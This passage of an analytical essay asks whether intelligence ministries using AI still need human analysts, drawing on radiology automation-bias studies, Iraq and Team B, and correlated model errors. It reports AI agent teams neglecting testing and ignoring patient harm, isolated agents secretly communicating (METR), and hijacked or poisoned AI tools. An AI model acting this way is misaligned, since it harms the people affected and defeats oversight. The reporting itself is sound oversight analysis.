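False alarms had the opposite effect. Readers cleared the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged 21% of the time without AI and 39% of the time with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which the AI marked three spots. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on their own, but only two did with the AI. The marks had low suspicion scores, which may have reassured the readers.

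Experienced mammogram readers could dismiss a wrong mark from the AI, but they were more likely to miss a cancer when the AI marked nothing. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that eye-tracking showed them looking at fewer points per second in those cases, and that the researchers attribute the misses to reduced search effort. The drop was only about 6%, though, which seems too small to explain the whole effect. The study was also small, and every reader did the unaided round first.

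Another experiment supports the idea that experience protects people from false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings cut the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 19 to 7 out of 30. Very experienced readers still rated 19 as normal. A veteran analyst may therefore quickly reject an AI's false warning of war but be slower to notice a danger the AI never mentions.

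A team led by Filippo Pesapane tested whether it helps radiologists to form a judgement before seeing the AI's, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Neither of the other mammography experiments tested this. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the team secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed a wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they gave their own rating first, they changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

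Reading first therefore did little to protect the final answer. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the 65 errors might have happened without the AI. The study also had only six readers, and the researchers made the AI wrong far more often than a working system would be. Both rates halved when the researchers added heatmaps showing which parts of the image the AI had relied on, but practice may have contributed, because all the readers used the heatmaps in the last round.

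The first answer is still valuable if someone records it. In those 61 cases, a reviewer could find in the file the correct judgement that the radiologist later abandoned. When the AI goes first, the radiologist never forms an independent answer to record. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, describes reading first as the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. The team's results suggest that a ministry also needs to keep the original answer where nobody can overwrite it.

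Seeing the AI's answer first can also lead to better decisions. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 doctors on difficult diagnostic cases, using a specially adapted version of GPT-4. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and then consulted the AI, and 85% when they could use it from the start. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, but doctors who used the AI from the start did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. The AI alone scored nearly 90%.

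A ministry with a very good AI might get better assessments this month by letting everyone see the AI's answer immediately. But it would lose the independent estimates it needs to find out when the AI is wrong and how much weight to give its analysts' judgements. It can still get some of these estimates, with less harm to its current assessments, by having analysts answer only some questions before they see the AI's answer.

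The AI's judgement also needs to be independent of the analyst's. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case on its own before considering the doctor's answer. Yet its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases where it was given the doctor's answer, compared with only 3% of cases where it wasn't. An analyst who tells the AI "I think this is an exercise" and asks for a second opinion may get the same opinion back.

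### Freedom to disagree

An analyst may find it safer to agree with the AI even when they think it is probably wrong. Agreeing only takes a signature, while an analyst who disagrees has to write an explanation, delay the assessment and perhaps argue with a manager. An analyst who follows the AI into a mistake can also say that everyone relied on the system, but one who overrides it and turns out to be wrong has nobody else to blame.

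Managers can make this worse by judging analysts on how often their objections prove right. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the analyst was wrong in 69% of the disagreements with the AI. A manager might conclude that the analyst should object less, even though the disagreements as a whole included most of the AI's errors. An agency can also discourage objections by cutting the offices that make them.

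But people may find it easier to contradict a machine than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports an experiment in which a second radiologist reviewed a first reading by either a person or an AI. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms. A junior analyst might similarly be more willing to criticise an AI's draft than a senior colleague's, at least until senior colleagues start endorsing the AI's drafts.

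### A route to the decision-maker: Iraq in 2002

The dispute among American intelligence agencies over Iraq's nuclear programme shows how little a correct dissent may achieve. In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment that records their disagreements. Most of them judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme at about the time the inspectors left. They considered Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes important evidence because they thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

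The State Department's intelligence bureau, known as INR, disagreed. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain the relevant capabilities. But the National Intelligence Council recorded that INR considered the evidence "inadequate to support" a judgement that Iraq had a comprehensive programme. Technical experts at the Department of Energy had concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. INR thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq wanted so many and made so little effort to hide the purchases. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted the programme.

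INR reached a different conclusion mainly by judging the available evidence differently. The Department of Energy, whose experts had supplied the analysis of the tubes, still agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. INR did not object in the key judgements to the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, a claim that was also wrong. An office that judges one question independently can therefore still share everyone else's mistake on another.

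The dissent had an official route to decision-makers, since INR's view of the nuclear programme appeared with the key judgements. But INR's warning that claims about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" was in an annex on page 84, while the report of a possible uranium deal with Niger was on page 24. A busy official could easily have read the report without the warning.

The public had even less chance of seeing the dissent. On 4 October, three days after the classified estimate, the CIA's director published an unclassified paper. The two versions' main conclusions were almost identical, according to a Senate chapter titled *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, but the Carnegie Endowment (2004) found striking differences between the texts. The public paper stated that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. INR agreed that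 Saddam wanted them, but readers didn't learn that it saw no adequate evidence of a restarted programme.

Congress voted a week later to authorise force. According to the National Security Archive (2006), the White House released parts of the dissents only on 18 July 2003, four months after the invasion began. INR's argument couldn't influence anyone who hadn't seen it. Nobody can know whether a more prominent dissent would have changed the vote. Members who supported the war because of chemical and biological weapons might have voted the same way.

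### Independent and wrong: Team B in 1976

In 1976, the CIA invited a group of outside analysts, known as Team B and led by the historian Richard Pipes, to challenge its view of the Soviet Union. The president's advisory board on foreign intelligence had wanted an experiment in competitive analysis. Team B had great freedom in re-examining the data behind the official estimates of Soviet nuclear forces and objectives, but its accuracy was poor.

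In its report, which the CIA later released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the team concluded that official analysts relied too much on data from technical collection and neglected what the Soviets wrote about strategy. It also accused them of mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. For example, American officials saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and supposed that Soviet leaders did too. Team B believed Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and were seeking superiority in every branch of the military. It warned that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

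The team greatly overestimated Soviet strength. It described the Soviet economy as large and expanding and predicted a rapid military build-up, according to the encyclopaedia article *Team B*. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar quoted in the article, later concluded that virtually all of the team's criticisms were wrong.

Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing mirror-imaging and changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. Mirror-imaging is a real error, but the team could have been right to warn against it and still wrong about Soviet plans. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a CIA draft memorandum from February 1977, considered both discarding the team's report and treating it as a "useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

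The team's design made an exaggerated answer likely. Its members were "deliberately selected" from experts who already took a more sombre view of the Soviet threat. They were asked whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than officially estimated, but not to look equally hard for signs that the official estimates were too alarming. They had at most twelve weeks, which they called insufficient. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that the team represented only one segment of opinion and spent much of its effort criticising old estimates instead of producing alternatives to the current one.

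Team B was free from pressure to agree with the CIA, but its selection and instructions gave it strong reasons to disagree in one direction. A ministry could repeat the mistake by hiring known AI sceptics and asking them where its system underestimates danger. The ministry would learn more by also asking where the system overestimates danger, and by including people who expect the system to be right.

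Independence made INR's correct dissent possible, but it also allowed Team B to reach wrong conclusions. Team B apparently had more influence on American analysis than INR had on the decision to invade Iraq. A minister therefore has to judge a dissent by its reasons. INR's reasons about the tubes were specific enough for other engineers to check, whereas Team B's central claims were about Soviet leaders' intentions, which were much harder to verify.

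## Could a second AI do the checking instead?

A ministry that wants a second opinion could buy another AI system from a rival company instead of employing human analysts. It could give this system the same 1,000 reports a month and investigate whenever the two assessments differ. If this caught as many errors as human analysts do, the ministry would lose one of its main reasons for paying them.

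### The case for several AIs

A second AI is very cheap. The experiments reported in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) put hundreds of test questions to as many as 67 models and cost about $270 in usage fees. A specialist can take an afternoon to check a single assessment, while a second AI could check every assessment overnight, including those in languages that nobody at headquarters reads.

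A ministry can also stop the second AI from copying the first by not showing it the first one's answer. Analysts are harder to shield from that answer because they work in the same building and read the same summaries. The ministry can also measure in advance how often the second AI catches errors by planting them in thousands of old assessments, more than any analyst would agree to check.

Adding a person may bring little benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that AI beat people by an average of 19 percentage points across nine datasets, and that adding human answers improved on AI alone by only about 0.3 points. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no gain from combining the best human expert with the best model in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, where the only pairing that helped was two AIs, and only slightly.

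Pfaff also recommends using several models, though alongside human judgement. But by the earlier weighting formula, a second AI helps only if its errors differ enough from the first one's.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

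When two models were both wrong, better models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even if different companies had built them. Two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer in about 60% of these cases, according to the regression that Kim and colleagues report for the first set. That rises to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Sharing a developer added only two points. Good models make fewer errors, so two good models don't necessarily let more errors through than two bad ones. Some of this agreement may also be harmless, because a better model's wrong answers may be closer to the right one.

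*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored lower than the best single model (84.3% versus 90.5%), even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Chen counted how often models from 21 providers, including the leading ones of June 2026, all failed on the same question. They all failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), and a smaller group of 18 models all failed on 5 of 63 programming problems (7.9%). On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but when Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, they all failed on 10 of them (12.7%). When dozens of models choose among four options, at least one will usually guess right, but a ministry's questions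 rarely come with options.

These counts are small, so the percentages are rough, but they show why an agency that buys five AIs can't judge its safety just by comparing the AIs in pairs. For maths, a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail together on 2.1% of problems. They actually did so more than twice as often, apparently because some questions are hard for every model.

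Buying the second AI from a rival developer may help only a little. On Chen's two mixed sets of questions, errors correlated at 0.46 and 0.38 between model families, compared with 0.53 and 0.40 within them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. An agency should therefore choose its second AI by measuring how much its errors differ from the first AI's, rather than by who developed it.

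### Are people's mistakes more different?

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers gave 3,957 tasks, such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan, to AI models and to groups of three crowd workers. The people and the models were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%. The errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, compared with only 0.41 between people's errors and those of either model. Someone who always picked the better of two answers would have scored 78 to 79% when choosing between a human answer and a model's, and 75% when choosing between the two models' answers.

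Nobody had such a person available. Shi and colleagues tried automatic methods for choosing between the human and AI answers, but these did slightly worse on average than using the better of the two. Chen found the same problem with choosing between AIs. AI help also made people much less useful as a check. Without help, they were right on 37% of the tasks that Sonnet got wrong, but with Sonnet's suggestions they were right on only 21%.

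Forecasting studies report much higher correlations, but these are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between GPT-5 and people on ForecastBench. A correlation that high would make human forecasters almost useless as a check.

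Both studies measure error as the gap between a forecast and what happened, which inflates the correlation. If two forecasters rightly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, both are 70 points off in the same direction, although neither made a mistake. There may also be something wrong with the ForecastBench data, because the human forecasts in it had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always answering 50%. When Byun and Wilder instead compared predictions of how large an effect social-science experiments would find, the correlation between GPT-5 and people was only 0.22.

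Models also make some of the same mistakes. All the models in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) predicted that scientific advances would come later than they did, typically by between four months and more than two years. A ministry that consulted all of them about a rival's weapons research would get the same false reassurance from each. But human forecasters might not have corrected the error, since they have also underestimated AI progress.

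### How many errors get past both?

Suppose two AIs look for the same 1,000 serious errors and each misses 100. If their misses are unrelated, the second AI catches 90 of the 100 that the first one missed, and only 10 get past both. With miss rates a and b and a correlation of r between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

joint misses = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

A human analyst in this example is much worse than either AI and misses 30% of the errors.

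| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs, each missing 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Two AIs, each missing 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| AI missing 10%, human missing 30% | 0.1 | 4.4% |
| Two AIs, each missing 10% | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| AI missing 10%, human missing 30% | 0.41 | 8.6% |
| AI missing 10%, human missing 10% | 0.41 | 4.7% |

Under the correlations assumed in the first three rows, the human is a better partner for the AI than a second AI is, despite missing three times as many errors. But this advantage disappears once the correlation between the human and the AI exceeds about 0.18.

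The last three rows use the correlations that Shi and colleagues measured, and in those rows the second AI clearly outperforms the weaker human. The human would have to miss no more than about 17% of the errors to do as well. But those correlations come from crowd workers judging short tasks, who are a poor stand-in for a country specialist with her own sources. Her errors may be much less like an AI's. Nobody has measured the correlation for such specialists, and the choice between a person and a second AI depends on it.

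An agency could measure this by planting errors in old assessments, running the first AI on them, and giving the errors it missed to both a second AI and some analysts. Sound assessments would be mixed in so that nobody could score well by objecting to everything. To tell 5.5% from 4.4% reliably, the agency would need roughly 300 errors that the first AI had missed, which would mean planting about 3,000. The AIs would do most of the work, since the analysts would see only those 300 errors and the sound assessments.

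The 10% miss rate needs testing too. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), six leading models tried to find the step at which another AI's work had gone wrong. The best accuracy was 63% on short scientific tasks but only 27% on long programming tasks. Every model either missed many failures or raised many false alarms. An assessment built from 1,000 reports resembles the long tasks more than the short ones.

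### When everyone uses the same AI

Sharing an AI can do harm even when it works normally. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate remaining on its list.

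If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If they rank candidates separately and disagree about who is best, the second firm gets its own first choice, who is better on average than the second name on an equally accurate list. Using the algorithm gives each firm a more accurate list but removes this benefit. For any level of human accuracy, there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, although both would hire better people if neither did. A near-perfect algorithm removes the problem, since its first two choices would be the best two candidates.

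The same could happen to two allied intelligence services that each have time to investigate only one lead. It applies less well to two ministries that want the same forecast, because both can use a good one. But if that forecast were wrong, both ministries would be wrong.

Several replies to this worry favour AI. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can combine several algorithms, and in its simulations such a system did slightly better than separate ones. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in hiring markets of this kind and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs and found that employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when each used a recent model from a different company. The recent models' errors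 were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for this.

### When AIs check each other's work

Two AIs might do better if they discussed their answers. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion improves accuracy in groups of different models but not among copies of one model. Giving each AI its own share of the evidence also helps, because it keeps them from all following the same lead.

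Teams of AI agents can also become careless in ways familiar from human organisations. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching 95% of cases and a cost goal that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 35 and 36 points with two weaker models, and five points or less with the two weakest.

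The agents in a team tested the finished system less often than single agents did. When they saw that it would harm patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as someone else's job. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing harm accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. In a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models and this explanation fitted less well. A team's behaviour on one task therefore does not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

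Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, helped with most models. The most reliable remedy also included a written statement of what the whole system had to achieve. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and each team used a single model, so mixed teams might behave differently.

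This gives a ministry reason not to rely on the number of reviewers. If one AI drafts an assessment and four others each review a part of it, all five may leave the overall conclusion to somebody else. But the safety lead in these experiments was itself an AI, so the remedy is not a reason to hire people. A ministry would also need to make sure its checkers are separate, because METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had managed to communicate.

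### Who decides when two AIs disagree?

Suppose one AI puts the chance of mobilisation at 4% and the other at 30%. The minister knows that the question deserves attention, but not which AI to believe. A third AI could break the tie, but then somebody has to decide whether to trust the third. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes the problem a layperson faces in choosing between rival experts. The minister consulted the AIs because she couldn't assess the evidence herself, and for the same reason she can't easily tell which of them has assessed it better.

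She may not need to. If the second AI has been more accurate on 300 earlier questions about troop movements, she can favour it without understanding its reasoning, much as patients choose surgeons. She can also ask both systems which fact would change their estimates. If they say it depends on whether the neighbour has cancelled its soldiers' leave, a junior officer can try to find out by phone.

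Laypeople may also be able to judge an argument between experts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), participants said which of two opposing statements they believed, followed three rounds of debate, then answered again. Debate helped people correct their judgements but did not help weaker AI models, which suggests that a human official may be a better judge than a weaker third AI.

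Employing analysts doesn't remove the need to decide whom to trust either. In 2002, human experts disagreed about what Iraq's aluminium tubes were for, and American leaders still had to choose between them.

This reply works well for questions that get a clear answer within months. It is weaker for rare events like mobilisation, because the record contains too few of them. Someone also has to grade the record, and an AI is a risky choice for that. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they make the same mistake. The phone call also works only if the ministry still has an officer who knows whom to ring.

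Track records and simple tests also don't help with errors that two AIs share. If both systems report 4%, the minister has no dispute to settle and no reason to ask for a test. Someone who has noticed the field hospitals, and who didn't learn about the border from either system, would have to question the figure.

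## When would an agency have to work without its AI?

The ministry might lose its AI, either because the system stops answering or because nobody dares to act on its answers. Whether it then needs human analysts depends largely on whether another AI could take over.

### Five ways to lose an AI adviser

The entries in this table are rough judgements, since governments have relied on AI advice too briefly for anyone to have counted the failures.

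| Cause of the loss | Warning | How long it may last | Could another AI take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | None | Hours or days | Yes, unless both depend on the same cloud company or network |
| Withdrawal by the supplier | Hours to months | Weeks, or for good | Usually, and an older model from the same supplier may still work |
| Ban by the government itself | Days to months | Months or years | Yes, but the agency may first have to approve it for secret material |
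| Compromise by an adversary | None, and the agency may not notice for months | Until investigators know what the intruder changed | Only if the intruder can't reach it too |
| Loss of trust after misbehaviour | Sometimes weeks of bad signs | Until someone shows that the fault is gone | Only if it doesn't have the same fault |

An outage is usually the mildest of these. If a data centre fails, the ministry switches to a second supplier or waits a few hours. But a second supplier is a less reliable backup if it shares a cloud company or a cable with the first. If each supplier's AI is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down together for less than an hour a year. That rises to more than nine hours if a tenth of each one's downtime has a shared cause. An attacker who cuts the ministry's internet connection also cuts off both, although a model on the ministry's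 own servers could keep running.

Suppliers usually announce when they will retire an old model, but a model can also become unavailable without notice. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models kept working.

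Fable 5 came back after 18 days, but Mythos 5 came back only for American organisations that the government had approved. The Associated Press's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) adds that in the same week OpenAI was limiting its new model to approved customers at the administration's request. A ministry outside the United States that had bought the newest model from each company could therefore have had access to neither. It would still have had last year's models, so for most questions the loss would have been small.

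An adversary who compromises an AI has a strong reason to keep it running. The Record reported that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that this tool, one of Binance's own, was the only new element in the attack.

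A theft of that size is hard to miss, but a foreign ministry whose AI an enemy had hijacked might notice only that its assessments had become slightly more reassuring. A replacement AI would help only if the intruder couldn't compromise it through the same accounts or doctored documents. The ministry would also have to work out when the tampering began without relying on the suspect system.

Misbehaviour can make AI politically unusable even when a better system exists. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. The algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. After a scandal like that, a minister would struggle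 to justify switching immediately to another algorithm. A rival's model might also have the same fault if the fault came from training methods that all the developers share.

### The order to drop Claude

The largest real test so far came when the US government banned its own AI supplier, Anthropic. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the company had held a $200 million defence contract since July 2025. After American forces captured Venezuela's president in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a defence software company, whether the forces had used Claude in the raid.

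*Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, thought a question that Anthropic called routine signaled a threat to the military's access to its software. He wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a task in the next operation, and he took this worry to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Michael also feared that a rogue developer could poison the model to make it give false answers.

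Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department and its contractors 180 days to remove the products from defence work. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that she would consider exemptions only for critical operations with no viable alternative.

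Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government-wide ban and one designation on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled that the measures were "illegal and baseless" and were retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

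A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without a bad motive, and that Anthropic was one because it had trained restrictions into Claude that changed what the product would do. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude from its systems and from its contractors' defence work. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, as ETV Bharat reports in *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

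Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request. At the start of December, Claude was lawful in civilian agencies but barred from the Pentagon.

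### What the agencies did without it

The agencies mostly switched to another AI. On 2 March, the first working day after the order, the State, Treasury and Health departments told staff to stop using Claude, according to Reuters' *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The State Department moved its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model. This moved the cutoff for the chatbot's information back to May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), so diplomats would have needed another source to learn about a government elected in 2025.

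FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation* reports that six agencies had ended their contracts with Anthropic or stopped using Claude by the time of Judge Lin's first order. TechRadar's *Judge blocks Trump crackdown on Anthropic, restoring Claude access* reports that some civilian staff then got Claude back, along with their old conversations. The ban lasted about a month for them.

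The Pentagon took much longer. Its intelligence platform, Palantir's Maven Smart System, contained prompts and workflows built with Claude, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of the software. One government contractor told Reuters that certifying a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026). Some staff delayed the change because they thought Claude was better or expected the dispute to end.

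Accounts conflict on when the Pentagon finished moving its work off Anthropic's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. On 5 October, 220 days after the president's order, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* (MyJoyOnline) reports that several people told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran, and that Claude was embedded in Maven.

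Staff took back a little of the work. One official told Reuters that they were in some cases searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Excel. This is much less than producing the assessments themselves, and the main response was to bring in OpenAI, xAI and Google. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute.

So the episode supports having several suppliers more than having a corps of human analysts. If the Pentagon had approved three models for classified work in 2025, it could probably have dropped one of them much faster. Advocates of human analysts can't fairly cite the episode as a time when the government needed such analysts and didn't have them.

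It was also an easy test, because the government chose the timetable and kept using Claude, during a war, while it prepared the replacements. If an intruder or a severed cable had cut off access, the government wouldn't have had seven months to prepare. Its reluctance to stop using Claude also shows how hard it would be for people reading by hand to replace an AI that sorts vast amounts of information. Human analysts filling in would have to concentrate on the few questions that matter most that week.

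Independent analysts would have been useful for one job the switch created, judging the new models. A contractor complained in March that xAI's Grok often answered the same query inconsistently. In September Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. These are impressions from people with something at stake, and a faster model is not necessarily more accurate. A new model has no track record yet, but a ministry whose analysts still made their own forecasts could compare them with the model's from the first week.

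### Would removal take years?

Members of Congress expect some removals to be much slower than the Pentagon's. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the foreword, the chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. The chairmen write that removing such deeply embedded technology takes years and costs taxpayers billions.

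This is only an analogy for AI models. Crews have to visit a phone mast to replace its equipment, whereas the State Department took weeks at most to replace the model behind its chatbot. Even the Pentagon's seven months, for an unusually complicated system, is well short of years.

The committee found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track. This strengthens the claim, because an organisation can't remove a model it doesn't know it has. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A firm that banned Kimi by name could easily overlook Composer. An agency should therefore expect a removal to take months if it keeps a list of its models and what each one feeds into, and it might well need years without such a list.

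No supplier can switch off an open-weight model running on the ministry's own servers, but the government can still ban its use. Mint reports that an order made public in October barred the Chinese model DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, and the committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work.

### What stays behind when the AI goes

If no other AI can take over, the ministry has to rely on its staff, who may not be able to do what their predecessors did. Frimpong calls the effects that outlast an AI system "AI debris", and one of them is lost capability. Once the system is gone, Frimpong expects organisations to find that they have too few skilled staff, that unwritten know-how has disappeared and that there is less confidence in human judgement. Organisations often assume instead that human skill will return.

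*AI Debris* is a conceptual paper with no new data, and its support for this claim is narrower than its references suggest. It cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation* that automating routine work leaves people badly prepared for the rare moments when they must step in. It also cites a 2018 paper by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, but that concerns the accounting firm described earlier, where the accountants did relearn the task. Frimpong's other example is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after finding it biased against women, but he acknowledges that nobody has documented how the tool affected recruiters' judgement. The paper therefore adds little to the earlier evidence, which gave agencies more reason to worry about their recruits than about their veterans.

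Frimpong's other kinds of debris may cause trouble sooner. One is AI-generated data that the organisation filed as fact. Suppose the ministry discovers that someone tampered with its AI and calls in the fallback team. The team opens the archive to see what the neighbour's army normally does in spring, and finds three years of AI assessments that describe each build-up as an exercise. It can't tell which to believe without checking the original reports, which the ministry may not have kept.

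Procedures shaped by the AI can outlast it too. If the assessment form still offers only two explanations for the troops, an exercise or an attack, the team inherits the AI's framing even without seeing its answer. Frimpong proposes that organisations withdrawing a system preserve a record of the decisions it influenced. A ministry could do this more easily by marking AI-written entries from the start.

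### Sextants and autopilots

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made the skill seem obsolete. It resumed in 2015 with a few hours of basic instruction. Navy officers told the Capital Gazette, a newspaper in Annapolis, that they were worried about attacks on the satellite system and the lack of a backup.

The Navy's experience shows that an institution with an excellent machine can still decide that a much less accurate human method is worth having. The Navy waited more than a decade and then restored the skill with a short course, but a foreign ministry couldn't count on doing the same. The Navy could wait because the stars had hardly moved, the method was in textbooks, and merchant navy officers were still learning it. What an analyst knows about a neighbour's army goes out of date within a few years,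 and there may be no textbook. Navigators can also compare a star fix with the satellite position on the same day, while analysts get feedback much more slowly.

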